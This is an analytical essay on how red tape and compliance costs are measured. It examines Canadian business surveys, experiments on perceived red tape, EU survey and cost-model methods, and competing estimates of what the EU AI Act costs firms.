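An owner knows roughly what a rule costs the firm but often cannot see the harm it prevents for other people. Two hypothetical towns require landscapers to keep pesticides away from streams and to record every application, which costs each firm C$3,000 a year. In the first town, the stream feeds wells, and the rule keeps people downstream from getting ill. In the second, the pesticide breaks down before it reaches anybody. The landscapers in both towns fill in the same records and never meet the people downstream, so on average they would give the same answers to CFIB's question. But the removable cost is zero in the first town and C$3,000 per firm a year in the second.

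Statisticians call this an identification problem. Two different situations produce the same data, so collecting more of the same data can't show which one is real. Surveying every landscaper in both towns would eliminate the margin of error but still wouldn't answer the question.

Even when a rule protects the owner's own staff, one firm's experience is weak evidence of whether it works. The landscaping company from the cost example bought C$6,000 of safety equipment over two years. Suppose one in 50 firms of that size would have a serious accident each year without such equipment, and the equipment prevents all of these accidents. In any given year, 49 of the 50 owners would have had no accident anyway and could reasonably conclude that they wasted their money. The fiftieth wouldn't know that the equipment had prevented one. Pooled accident records from firms with and without the equipment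 could reveal the benefit, but an owner filling in a questionnaire doesn't have them.

CFIB also asks for one percentage to cover federal, provincial and municipal rules together. If the landscaper answers 35 percent, CFIB's method counts C$8,845 of the firm's C$25,272 as red tape. Even a government that accepted this figure would not know what to cut. The owner may have meant the pesticide records, a slow permit office or an unnecessary hour on every tax form, and removing these would affect the public in very different ways.

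The 35 percent estimate could be too high or too low. Owners have a financial reason to undervalue rules that protect others, but they can also miss waste. Someone who has filed the same form for 20 years may not know that another province uses one half as long. Officials would have the opposite bias if CFIB surveyed them, since they know what a rule is for and don't pay to comply with it. CFIB acknowledges in the summary of its 2021 edition that nobody can say precisely what share of the burden is red tape, and offers the owners' estimate instead.

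### What owners can observe

The best defence of the question is that owners can see plenty of waste from inside a firm. They know when they have given two agencies the same information, and when two officials give them contradictory instructions, they know at least one is wrong. They can judge both cases without knowing what the rule achieves for the public.

The comments CFIB collected in 2020 include many cases of this kind. A bookkeeper in British Columbia called the tax agency when its lines opened at 9 a.m. and was told the wait was 45 minutes. An Ontario salon owner said it could take conversations with three people at the health department to get an answer about its guidelines, because the first two didn't have the information. A hearing clinic in New Brunswick lost the right to take new clients from the workers' compensation board after missing a registration step that, according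 to the owner, the board's email hadn't mentioned. In testimony available on openparliament.ca, a CFIB witness told members of Parliament about a confusing form that took two hours to understand, including a call to a government helpline.

Owners' preferred remedies also fit this defence. When CFIB asked owners in 2024 what would help them comply, 80 percent chose simpler rules and guidance in plain language, and owners are good judges of whether they can understand a form. The second most popular choice, at 76 percent, was reducing the total number of regulations. To judge which regulations to cut, owners would need to know which ones the public could do without.

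It also counts in the owners' favour that their answers are fairly moderate. A respondent who only wanted to help CFIB's campaign could have written 90 percent, but the average owner accepted about two thirds of the burden as necessary. (Then again, "about a third" is the sort of number that people might give when they feel that there is too much of something and have no way to measure it.)

Removing visible waste can cost the public money. A tax agency that wants to answer every call within five minutes has to hire staff, and taxpayers pay for them. CFIB's question leaves out this cost, so an owner can count a 45-minute wait as red tape without considering whether a shorter one would be worth the money. The objection is weaker for a duplicate form, because dropping it would probably save the government work too.

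CFIB did not ask about duplication, delays and contradictory advice separately from rules that owners consider pointless, so its data don't show how much of the 35 percent comes from problems that owners can observe. Those problems could account for most of the C$17.9 billion or very little of it.

### Experiments on what people call red tape

Researchers in public administration have tested what influences these judgements. In a typical experiment, participants read about a person dealing with a government office and rate how much red tape was involved. The researchers randomly vary details of the story, so any differences in the ratings beyond chance must come from those details.

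Kaufmann and Feeney (2014), in *Beyond the rules*, varied how burdensome a procedure was and whether it ended well for the person involved. People saw less red tape when the outcome was good, regardless of the burden, and the two factors affected their ratings "in equal measure". If business owners respond the same way, an owner's view of a permit system could depend as much on whether the city granted the permit as on the work of applying.

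The experiment had only 81 participants. In a simple comparison between two equal groups drawn from that number, the difference would have a margin of error of about 0.44 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary from person to person). An effect would have to be at least that large to stand out from chance, and that is a considerable effect for a change to a short story. The margin is also wide enough that one of the "equal" effects could be much larger than the other.

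Hansen and Halling (2026), in *Not Just the Rules*, confirmed the direction of the result with far more people. Their experiment, with 1,624 participants in Denmark, randomly varied both the demands on the applicant and the outcome. An experiment of that size can detect effects less than a quarter as large as those detectable with 81 people. They also analysed about 4,000 real dealings with public offices from a German survey. In both studies, people who got a favourable result reported a lighter burden. The German data are weaker evidence because people with straightforward cases may have had both an easier procedure and a better result, but random assignment rules out that explanation in the Danish experiment. Hansen and Halling conclude that their results cast doubt on how far self-reported burdens reflect the requirements themselves.

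An experiment in South Korea comes closest to CFIB's subject. In *Red Tape, Rule Legitimacy, and Public Service Motivation*, Ahn and Campbell (2022) asked 558 citizens to read about an application to a fictional pandemic relief fund for small businesses. In half of the versions, the applicant got the money. Some participants also read that stakeholders and experts had helped write the rules, others read that the rules contributed to their goals, and the rest read neither. Participants rated red tape lower when the applicant got the money, but neither kind of information about the rules had a consistent effect.

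The second result is a bigger problem for CFIB than the first. Whether a rule achieves its goal should decide whether its cost is red tape, yet telling participants that the rules worked made no reliable difference to how much red tape they perceived. With about 186 people in each information group, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, but probably not a large one. Among participants strongly motivated to serve the public, however, the information that the rules worked did reduce perceived red tape, while the information about who had helped write them increased it.

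An American experiment on driver's licences supports the same conclusion. In *Rationale and process transparency do not reduce perceived red tape*, Kaufmann, Ingrams and Jacobs (2022) told participants what a burdensome licensing procedure was for and how officials had arrived at it. The explanations didn't reduce the red tape participants perceived. Participants may not have believed them, since explaining a rule's purpose is weaker than proving that the rule works.

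People do respond to some real faults in a procedure, though. In an earlier experiment about jury duty summonses, the same three researchers varied whether officials applied the rules consistently. *Being Consistent Matters* (Ingrams, Kaufmann and Jacobs, 2021) found that American participants saw less red tape when officials were consistent, and that the improvement was greater when the outcome was also favourable. This supports the defence of CFIB's question, since contradictory treatment is something owners can see. But a favourable outcome also lowered the red tape ratings in this experiment.

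Temperament may also matter. In Leiden University's *Why rules don't work for some of the population* (2024), doctoral researcher Ritsart Plantenga distinguishes people who rely mainly on intuition and past experience from those who rely mainly on reasoning. He found that the two groups experience regulatory burden differently, and he argues that bad experiences accumulate among intuitive people until concern turns into anger. One bad inspection could then raise the percentage of the cost that an owner calls red tape across all the rules, including those unrelated to the inspection.

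These experiments don't show how much of CFIB's 35 percent comes from disappointing outcomes. Most of the participants were ordinary citizens reading about a single case, and they rated red tape on a scale instead of stating what share of a burden could be removed. An unfavourable outcome can also be evidence of how well the rules work. If a relief fund for struggling businesses rejects a struggling business, a reader might reasonably infer that its rules don't serve their purpose.

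Still, the three federal burdens that Canadian owners name most often are all taxes, and a tax return usually ends with a payment, however simple the form is. If unfavorable outcomes affect owners as they affected the participants in these experiments, some of what owners call red tape is dislike of paying the tax, which better forms wouldn't reduce.

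## How European surveys and official models count the burden

The European Investment Bank's *EIB Investment Survey 2025* (2025) puts a price on regulation without asking firms whether they find it wasteful. Interviewers ask how many staff a company employs to assess and comply with "mandatory or voluntary regulatory requirements and standards" and to do the related reporting. The bank then divides those employees' wages by the company's turnover. For an invented manufacturer with a turnover of €20 million and four compliance staff who cost €50,000 each, the calculation is:

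4 × €50,000 ÷ €20,000,000 = 1.0%

Across the EU, the average in 2025 was 1.1 percent of turnover. It was 1.8 percent for small and medium-sized firms and 0.4 percent for large ones.

The European Investment Bank's survey has a better sample than that of the Canadian Federation of Independent Business (CFIB). The bank uses stratified sampling, which means it groups firms by country, size and sector and draws some from each group. About 12,000 EU firms took part in 2025, according to the bank's press release, *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition and match US companies* (2025), and they did not have to belong to a lobby group. Firms can still refuse, but most of the questions are about investment, so an owner who hates paperwork has no special reason to answer.

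Multiplying the 1.1 percent by Europe's total turnover would not give a reliable cost in euros. The bank weights firms by value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services), so the figure appears to be an average of firms' percentages, which could be quite different from total compliance wages divided by total turnover. Suppose a wholesaler and a consultancy each have €1 million of value added. The wholesaler spends 0.2 percent of its €10 million turnover on compliance staff, and the consultancy spends 2 percent of its €1.25 million turnover. Their average is 1.1 percent, but together they spend €45,000 out of €11.25 million, or 0.4 percent.

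### What a count of compliance staff misses

The bank's measure covers only wages, leaving out lawyers' and auditors' fees, equipment, computing, and sales lost to delay. If the survey included a developer subject to the Illinois audit, it would count the salaries of staff who prepare documents for the auditor but not the auditor's fee. A firm that replaced an outside law firm with a cheaper in-house lawyer would appear to have more bureaucracy than before.

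CFIB's figures give some idea of how much this omission could matter. In its 2024 survey, wages made up about two thirds of the cost per employee in the smallest Canadian firms, but only a fifth in firms with 100 or more employees. If European firms resemble Canadian ones in this respect, the bank's figure for large firms is much too low, and the gap between large and small firms is narrower than 0.4 and 1.8 percent suggest. (The comparison is rough, because so few large Canadian firms answered.)

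The bank also counts work that no law requires, because its question covers voluntary standards. For example, a food company's staff might work on an organic label that brings in customers. Companies in the AI Pact, a European Commission scheme, have pledged to follow parts of the AI Act before they have to. The bank's figure would include staff who work on those pledges, although some of that work belongs in the baseline.

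Counting people instead of hours gives imprecise results for small firms. A company with nine employees that names one person reports 11 percent of its staff on compliance, even if that person spends one day a week on it. A very small firm that answers in whole people can report only nobody or more than a tenth of its staff. Among small and medium-sized firms, 22 percent reported more than a tenth and 20 percent reported nobody, whereas 91 percent of large firms fell in between. Rounding to whole people may explain part of that difference.

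The bank calls its result a proxy for the "cost of bureaucracy", but the figure does not separate waste from useful work. It includes all the time an engineer spends testing brakes to meet a safety standard and all the time a clerk spends sending the same form to two agencies. A web summary by the European Investment Bank describes the 1.1 percent more accurately, as the cost of time spent meeting regulatory requirements.

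Firms' complaints about regulation don't closely follow the staffing figures. Large firms were slightly more likely than smaller ones to call business regulation an obstacle to investment (70 percent against 68), although they spend a much smaller share of turnover on compliance staff. In Estonia, 29 percent of firms put more than a tenth of their staff on compliance, and 53 percent called business regulation an obstacle. In Germany, a below-average share of firms put that much of their staff on compliance, but 83 percent called regulation an obstacle. German firms may be reacting to costs that the bank doesn't count, such as delays, or they may simply complain more, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

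For the 2026 edition, Ipsos' *The EIB Investment survey* set a target of reaching around 14,300 firms by telephone between March and June. Results have begun to appear. ACTMedia's *About 70% of Romanian companies made investments last year below EU average* (2026) again lists regulation among the obstacles to investment in Romania, but gives no new figure for the cost of compliance staff.

### Pricing one reporting duty at a time

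Governments usually need the cost of a particular rule, which neither CFIB's total nor the bank's percentage can provide. For reporting duties, many of them use the standard cost model:

yearly cost = hours per report × hourly wage × number of firms × reports per firm per year

The European Commission used this kind of calculation for the Digital Omnibus, a package it proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. One proposal would remove the AI Act's requirement that providers register certain AI systems in an EU database. These systems are used in a high-risk field but qualify for an exemption, for example because they only do preparatory tasks. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind the estimated saving.

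The Commission started with 222,750 firms that use AI. It assumed that a third of them also develop it, that 10 percent of those developers have a system in a high-risk field, and that a fifth of those could claim the exemption. That left 1,485 firms. It allowed each one 2.5 hours to understand the requirements and enter the information, at €40 an hour:

2.5 hours × €40 × 1,485 firms × 1 registration a year = €148,500

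The model is supposed to price only the work that a rule adds, so an analyst first subtracts the baseline, or "business as usual". The Commission made the adjustment implicitly here, by assuming that providers already had the information at hand and only needed to upload it. If half an hour of the 2.5 hours went on a system description that firms would have written for their own records, the analyst would price two hours instead, and the total would fall to €118,800. (The half hour is invented.)

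This method has an advantage over surveys because critics can replace any input they doubt, which they cannot do with a business owner's answer of "35 percent". For example, the Commission thought that between 5 and 15 percent of AI applications might be high-risk. Using those values instead of 10 percent gives a saving of between about €74,000 and €223,000.

But the accuracy of the result depends on numbers that officials often have to guess. The Commission cites no firm that timed a registration. It also treats the saving as yearly, although a provider registers itself only once and then uploads information for each system. The cost would recur at the same level only if every affected firm had one new exempt system to register each year.

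The estimated burden can depend far more on the number of reports than on the hours each one takes. The Omnibus also proposed a single website for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which the Commission expected to halve the cost of a report from €440 to €220. For the 1,340 incidents reported in the data it used, that would save firms €294,800 a year. The Commission also calculated a saving of €41.5 million by assuming that firms would report all of an estimated 188,800 incidents under either system. But firms now spend only about €590,000, so reporting every incident through the new website would raise their costs roughly seventyfold. That might well be worth it, since more reports would give authorities a better picture of attacks.

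### Asking small firms about their experience

The Commission also consults small and medium-sized businesses through SME panels, questionnaires it distributes through a business support network. These collect opinions and experience rather than calculate a cost. The panel on the Digital Omnibus ran from September 4 to October 16, 2025, and received 106 responses.

When asked about difficulties with the AI Act, 30 percent of respondents mentioned uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied to them. Another 18 percent mentioned access to standards, guidance or other tools, and 13 percent weren't sure which authority was responsible. Only 8 percent named bureaucratic hurdles or duplication with existing procedures.

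These percentages come from 106 volunteers, so they can't represent Europe's 26 million small and medium-sized firms. But the panel revealed a problem that the standard cost model easily misses. A company that pays a lawyer to find out that the AI Act doesn't apply to it has spent money because of the Act, yet a formula that counts only firms that have to file something will leave it out. Clear guidance might help such a company more than a shorter form would. The panel can't show how much more, because it didn't measure what the uncertainty cost.

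### The savings estimates for the AI Act

The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the AI Act would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million a year. The registration duty is the smallest of the five items in that total.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| End firms' duty to ensure that staff understand AI ("AI literacy") | 1.65 million firms × 13.5% that use AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
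| Delay the high-risk rules until standards are available | 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) | €68–204 million |
| Move supervision of some AI systems to the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €30 × 8 hours × 250 days | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documentation for small mid-caps (firms just above the size limit for SMEs) | 25% × €8,000 × 1,250 firms | €2.5 million |
| End registration of exempt systems | 1,485 firms × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 |

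eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* attributed savings of €225 million a year to simplified documentation for smaller companies, but documentation accounts for only €2.5 million in the Commission's calculations. The reported figure probably also includes the €222.75 million from the literacy duty, which brings the total to €225.25 million.

The literacy estimate depends on the figure of €1,000 per firm. The Commission surveyed members of the AI Pact and received 44 responses. Of those who answered the question about the literacy duty's yearly cost, 36 percent chose the range from zero to €10,000, and 28 percent chose higher ranges. The published percentages are all consistent with 36 firms having answered. The Commission reasoned that the average for Europe must be much lower, because nearly half of the respondents had more than 750 employees and because companies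 train their staff in AI even without a legal duty. It settled on "up to" €1,000 on top of the cost of that voluntary training.

Both reasons are sound, and the second correctly subtracts business as usual. But the Commission didn't calculate the €1,000 figure from the survey or from training records. If the true average is €300, the saving is €67 million, and if it is €2,000, the saving is €446 million. The count of 1.65 million firms could also be too low, because it includes only those with ten or more employees, while the duty covered smaller ones too.

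The 34 percent in the second row is the amount by which the Commission expected compliance to cost more without harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that firms can follow to show that they meet the law. It took this from the AI Pact survey as well. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13.33 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 26.67 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent couldn't say. The Commission doesn't show how it averaged these answers, but using 80 percent for the top group and the midpoints of the other two ranges gives:

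(0.20 × 80) + (0.1333 × 65) + (0.2667 × 35) + (0.40 × 0) = 34

The last term counts every firm that couldn't say as expecting no increase. Averaging only the firms that gave a figure would raise the result to about 57 percent, and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The sample is also tiny. With 44 responses in all, the reported percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 firms answered the question, so either 9 or 18 gave a figure. The Commission applied these firms' expectations to its own 2021 estimate of the high-risk rules' cost.

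The smallest of these calculations, the documentation estimate, has a separate problem. The Commission started with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41 percent use AI, a third of those develop it, and 10 percent of the developers fall under the Act's requirements. Those assumptions give about 520 firms and a saving of roughly €1 million, but the Commission's figure is 1,250 firms, which is close to what the calculation gives without the 41 percent step.

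The Commission labels all five items "administrative cost savings", but most of the savings have little to do with paperwork. Training staff is a substantive cost, and so is much of the work that the high-risk rules require, such as improving a system's accuracy and security. The two items that clearly concern paperwork, documentation and registration, make up less than 1 percent of the total. The label matters politically because the EU has promised to cut administrative costs and reporting duties by at least 25 percent, or €37.5 billion, by 2030, with a target of 35 percent for small and medium-sized firms, according to the Council of the EU. Like the share in CFIB's survey, these targets rest on the assumption that a large part of the burden can be removed, but they are political goals and don't come from an assessment of which duties are useful.

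### What the Commission assumed about lost benefits

The savings count as cuts to red tape only if the public loses nothing when the duties disappear. The Commission argued that the public would lose very little. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), it said the whole digital package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 while upholding Europe's standards on safety and fundamental rights. In the staff document, it argued that the AI changes would not reduce safety because the Act would still cover the same systems and impose the same substantive requirements. It also argued that the literacy duty wasn't achieving its objective, and that registering exempt systems served little purpose because they posed no significant risk.

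The Commission conceded that delaying the high-risk rules could postpone their benefits for fundamental rights. It judged the delay proportionate because firms would otherwise face rules they could not follow, or could follow only at extreme cost. It didn't put a value on the postponed benefits, so they count as zero in the total.

The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, criticises this omission in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). It argues that the Commission claimed to have done a cost-benefit analysis but had only added up savings. It cites the Commission's own guidance that officials should assess indirect costs and benefits alongside any savings estimate, which "guarantees that cost savings do not reduce regulatory benefits."

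The Centre gives several examples of costs that the Commission ignored. The proposal would replace firms' AI literacy duty with encouragement of training by governments and the Commission, which could hardly do this well without spending money. Companies that had already prepared for the original start date of the high-risk rules might have to pay again to adapt. The Centre goes slightly too far when it also says that the Commission considered no costs for any of the amendments, because the estimate for the AI Office subtracts the 55 officials it would need from the 117 that national governments would no longer need. But the criticism is correct on the larger items, the literacy duty and the delay to the high-risk rules.

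The Commission's case is strongest on the delay. The European standards bodies had missed their deadline of August 31, 2025, and many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the Act. Starting on time would have made firms pay more to interpret the rules themselves, with fewer officials to check the result. If that is right, some of the extra spending would have provided no extra protection. With its 34 percent figure, the Commission tries to count only that part, though it could have claimed a larger saving by counting everything firms would avoid spending during the delay. Even so, people would go without the protection of the high-risk rules in the meantime. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much harm the rules would have prevented without standards in place, and neither the Commission nor the Centre estimates that.

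The Commission has a weaker case on the literacy duty. The duty had applied for only nine months when the Commission declared that it wasn't working, and the staff document's evidence mainly concerns firms' costs and their uncertainty over what counted as "sufficient" literacy. That is a good reason to clarify the duty. To show that it had no benefit, the Commission would have needed evidence about what employees knew or how they used AI, compared with employees of firms that had done nothing.

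Dropping the registration duty would save little and could make enforcement more expensive. Companies decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption, and the Centre points out that the database would have let authorities and the public see who had claimed it. Without it, officials may have to look for those systems themselves. At the Commission's own rate of €60,000 a year for an official, the saving of €148,500 would pay for about two and a half people across 27 countries. If enforcement needed more extra staff than that, dropping the duty would cost more than it saved, even before counting any harm from systems that companies had wrongly exempted.

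## Existing estimates of what AI rules cost

The European Commission based its estimate of the savings from delaying its high-risk AI rules on a 2021 forecast of their cost. That forecast drew heavily on an outside study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which put the cost of the AI Act's main requirements at €29,277 for every €170,000 of AI development, or about 17 percent.

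Lobbyists and consultants have reused that number ever since. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) turned it into a headline estimate of €31 billion, and *The AI Act* (Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, 2022) used it to model the costs of a single firm. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) instead drew on new interviews with AI companies, and The App Association (ACT), a trade group for app developers, commissioned a survey.

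American agencies have estimated hours of work as well as dollars. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compared official figures from California and the Commerce Department with answers from language models. Three months later, Rinehart applied the same method to New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*.

| Who | Which duty | Method | Estimate | Baseline subtracted? |
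|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, 2021 | Main EU requirements for high-risk AI | Standard cost model | €29,277 per €170,000 of AI | No; €18,629 after subtraction |
| Mueller, 2021 | Whole EU AI Act | 17% of all AI spending | €31 billion over five years | No |
| Pellegrino and colleagues, 2022 | EU AI Act, for one firm of 150 people | Four different models | €229,444 to €3,977,779 | Not in the two highest results |
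| Kilian and colleagues, 2025 | EU technical standards for high-risk AI | 23 interviews | From about €200,000 a year for smaller firms | Not stated |
| ACT, 2025 | Technology rules in the EU and UK | Survey plus assumed losses | $109,000 to $375,000 per firm a year | No |
| California's privacy agency, 2024 | Privacy risk assessments; automated decisions | Industry interviews and economists' judgement | 120 hours; 240 to 360 hours | In part |
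| US Commerce Department, 2024 | Quarterly reports on large models and computing clusters | Agency estimate | 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 firms | Not stated |
| Rinehart, June 2025 | Early text of the RAISE Act | Language models | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | Not stated |

None of these figures records what firms actually spent to comply with a rule. They are forecasts, or losses calculated partly from assumptions.

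### How the EU study reached €29,277

Renda and colleagues used a version of the standard cost model that also covers substantive work such as testing. They grouped the planned requirements under five headings (training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy) and listed the tasks in each. Tables that the German government uses to price regulation gave them a time for each task. They then added some purchases and part of an employee's year:

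- Listed tasks: 343.025 hours × €32 = €10,977
- Additional data: €500
- Security testing: €5,000
- One fifth of a full-time employee: €12,800
- Total: €29,277

The €32 is the average hourly wage in Europe's information and communication sector. Industry participants told the researchers it was too low for AI specialists. Doubling it for the listed tasks alone would raise the total to €40,254, or 24 percent of the system's value. The total also excludes external legal advice and the cost of launching late, which could be large for a company racing competitors to market.

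The €170,000 is the assumed cost of developing a typical customised system, which Renda and colleagues call an "AI unit". They took it from the price guides of companies that sell AI services, where prices ranged from $6,000 to $300,000. They argued that the exact value hardly matters, because the experts who checked the results judged compliance cost as a percentage of development cost.

The estimated compliance cost rises in proportion to the cost of the system. A €340,000 system counts as two units, so its compliance cost is twice that of a €170,000 system. A €170 million model would count as 1,000 units and have a compliance cost of €29 million, which includes paying someone to learn the same rules 1,000 times. Compliance for a €17,000 system would cost only €2,928, although its developer would have to read the rules too. The 17 percent is therefore a poor guide to the cost for any particular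 firm, especially one that builds very large or very small systems.

Renda and colleagues describe the €29,277 as an annual cost, but their totals for Europe include it only for units built in that year. If older systems continue to need the same work, these totals are too low.

The baseline subtraction is also rough. Renda and colleagues had no records of how much of the work firms already did, so they ranked industries by how intensively they use data. They assumed that IT, the leading industry, could avoid half of the compliance cost and that the others could avoid less but would catch up as firms learned from experience. In this model, hotels and restaurants reached 98 percent of IT's level of preparedness by 2025, while farming reached 16 percent. The average reduction grew from 9 percent to 36 percent, which lowered the cost per unit to €18,629, or 11 percent of the unit's value.

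Most of that reduction comes from firms getting faster at filling in the Act's documents. This lowers their compliance cost, but it isn't a baseline in the strict sense, because they would not have filled in those documents without the Act. The €18,629 is better read as a forecast of what firms would pay after a few years of practice, with some allowance for work they already did.

### From 17 percent to €31 billion

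Mueller, then an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wrote that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The press release from the Center for Data Innovation put the cost in 2025 alone at €10.9 billion. Renda and colleagues' projections show where a total of this size comes from. For 2021 to 2025, their yearly figures for the EU add up to:

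| What the projection counts | Five-year total |
|---|---|
| All AI, no baseline subtracted, higher market forecast | €31.3 billion |
| All AI, baseline subtracted, higher market forecast | €24.2 billion |
| High-risk AI only, baseline subtracted, higher market forecast | €2.4 billion |
| High-risk AI only, baseline subtracted, lower market forecast | €1.0 billion |

The headline figure matches the top row of the table, but the Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which Renda and colleagues assumed to be 10 percent of all AI. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, published in September 2021 by CEPS, the think tank that led the study, called the €31 billion figure grossly exaggerated because it applied the 17 percent to all AI and did not subtract the cost of what firms already did. Applying the rate to all AI was the much larger error. Subtracting existing costs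 removes about a quarter of the total, and counting only high-risk systems removes 90 percent of what is left.

Mueller's own paper doesn't support full coverage either, since it classified about 35 percent of the economy, by value, as high-risk. Applying that share to the top row would give €11 billion. CEPS objected to the 35 percent as well, because the Act regulates particular uses, not whole sectors. Software that grades students is high-risk, for example, but most other software in a school is not.

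Mueller defended his figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), saying it took into account the cost of a quality management system, the set of internal procedures that providers of high-risk AI must have. Commission staff answered that most AI companies already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". Either way, that cost can't justify the €31 billion total, because the calculation in the top row reaches it without any cost for quality management.

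He was more convincing when he said that the debate depended on how much AI would count as high-risk. CEPS assumed 10 percent and acknowledged that other researchers could reasonably challenge that figure. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) covered 113 European AI start-ups and found that between 33 and 50 percent of their systems would be high-risk. With those shares, the five-year total would be between €8 billion and €12 billion after subtracting the baseline. This suggests that €2.4 billion could be several times too low, although start-ups are only part of the market and the survey predates the final Act, which exempts some systems in high-risk fields.

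The €2.4 billion also excludes certification costs. Renda and colleagues estimated that an outside assessment would cost €16,800 to €23,000 per unit, and adding this cost brings the total to €4.4 billion. They assumed every high-risk system would need an outside assessment, but the final Act requires one only for some.

A 17 percent increase in cost would reduce what a firm can build on a fixed budget by about 15 percent, but only if everything it builds is high-risk.

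The high-risk rules didn't apply in any of the five years covered by the €31 billion headline estimate. Firms therefore couldn't have paid that amount to comply with them, though they may have spent money preparing.

The estimate was still used after it was corrected. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, again applied 17 percent to all AI investment in *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs* and got €11.9 billion for 2025. In March 2026 the head of the technology trade group DIGITALEUROPE used the old total in the headline of an article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The article itself gives no source for that total. It also gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year for the AI Act, which equals Renda and colleagues' upper figure for the whole world in 2025; their upper figure for the EU was €726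 million. The match may be a coincidence, since Bonefeld-Dahl cites a DIGITALEUROPE briefing for this number, not the 2021 study.

### What a small European firm would pay

Mueller also wrote that a small business could expect to pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thought he had probably added two of the study's figures: €330,000, the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system and certifying a first product, and €71,400 for a year of upkeep. Both figures come mainly from one person, Koen Cobbaert of the electronics company Philips, who described a medical-device company with 100 employees. Renda and colleagues showed his numbers to industry experts at a workshop, and six of the 11 who responded judged them the most realistic.

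For a firm of 50 people, the top of Mueller's size range, the same study gives a first-year total of €216,000 to €319,000. If the firm already has a quality system and only needs to upgrade it, the total is €159,000 to €202,000. These are large amounts for a small company, and the study warns that they could discourage firms from entering the market.

Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that the €400,000 would take 40 percent of an average small or medium-sized firm's profit, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 percent. But most of the €400,000 is a one-time expense. In later years, the €71,400 would take about 7 percent of the same profit. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) still cited €400,000 as the possible cost of compliance for some systems, though it correctly limited the 17 percent to projects the Act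 affects.

Bonefeld-Dahl put the cost higher still, writing that a company with 50 workers faces initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, eroding up to 40 percent of profits. The lower number is close to the top of Renda and colleagues' range, €319,000. For the higher one, she cites the German AI Association's study, by Kilian and colleagues, from which she takes €300,000 a year in operating costs, €100,000 for staff and over €200,000 for certification. These add up to €600,000, but staff and certification already come to €300,000, so if the operating costs consist of these two items, she has counted them twice.

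The German figures come from interviews with 23 AI providers, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. A summary of the study, also titled *Making digital regulation work*, gives a lower starting point of about €200,000 a year for small and medium-sized firms. The firms interviewed had studied the rules closely, which is an advantage over a general business survey. However, they had to estimate the cost of roughly 35 technical standards that the European standards bodies were still drafting. Twenty-three leading companies also can't represent the thousands of smaller ones that might have a single high-risk product.

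Robert Kilian, who co-wrote the study, sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would benefit from lighter rules, but he also runs CertifAI, a testing company that could gain customers from stricter rules. His co-author Linda Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm.

Pellegrino and colleagues show how much cost estimates can vary with the method. They modelled an AI company with 150 employees and about €23 million in revenue. When they treated all of its revenue as AI development and applied the 2021 study's cost per unit, compliance came to €3,977,779 a year and would have occupied 70.6 full-time staff, almost half of the workforce. Counting only the research and development budget, which was 15 percent of revenue, lowered the estimate to €610,947. When they instead priced the software and staff time the firm would need,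 the estimate was €301,200. Assuming help from EU-funded testing and innovation centres lowered it further, to €229,444.

The highest estimate is 17 times the lowest, for the same firm and the same law. The €301,200 estimate is the most believable of the four for a firm without outside help, because readers can check each item in it. It still comes from a model, which Pellegrino and colleagues said needed testing against real companies.

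### The survey of small technology firms

In 2025, the polling company TechnoMetrica surveyed more than 1,000 small and medium-sized technology firms online for ACT, asking firms in the EU, the UK and the United States directly about regulation. ACT's press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, reports that European and British firms lost an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year to delays. It also quotes ACT's president urging American lawmakers to "avoid a culture of compliance".

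ACT calculated the loss figures from some of the survey's answers and several assumptions. Firms didn't report these figures, which don't measure compliance spending. The executive summary gives the results without the questions, so readers can't tell whether respondents had the AI Act in mind. In the summary, ACT also blames data protection and competition laws. One firm it quotes complains about late access to Apple features such as iPhone Mirroring, a tool for controlling a phone from a computer.

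ACT's calculation has two parts. For lost revenue, it multiplied median revenue by the share of firms that had lost clients and by an assumed loss of 5 to 10 percent:

$2.15 million × 29% × 5–10% = $31,000 to $62,000

From the summary's wording, 29 percent of the developers *with delayed launches* appear to have lost clients, and only 58 percent of developers had such delays. If so, about 17 percent of all developers lost clients, and the average loss would be $18,000 to $36,000.

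The larger part is the savings that firms missed because they had to wait for AI models. ACT multiplied median operating expenses of $1.75 million by the length of the delay and by four factors: 85 percent of firms save money with AI, 60 percent face delays, half of the savings depend on the delayed models, and firms fail to recover 70 percent of what they lose. For a delay of a year, this gives:

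$1.75 million × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = about $312,000

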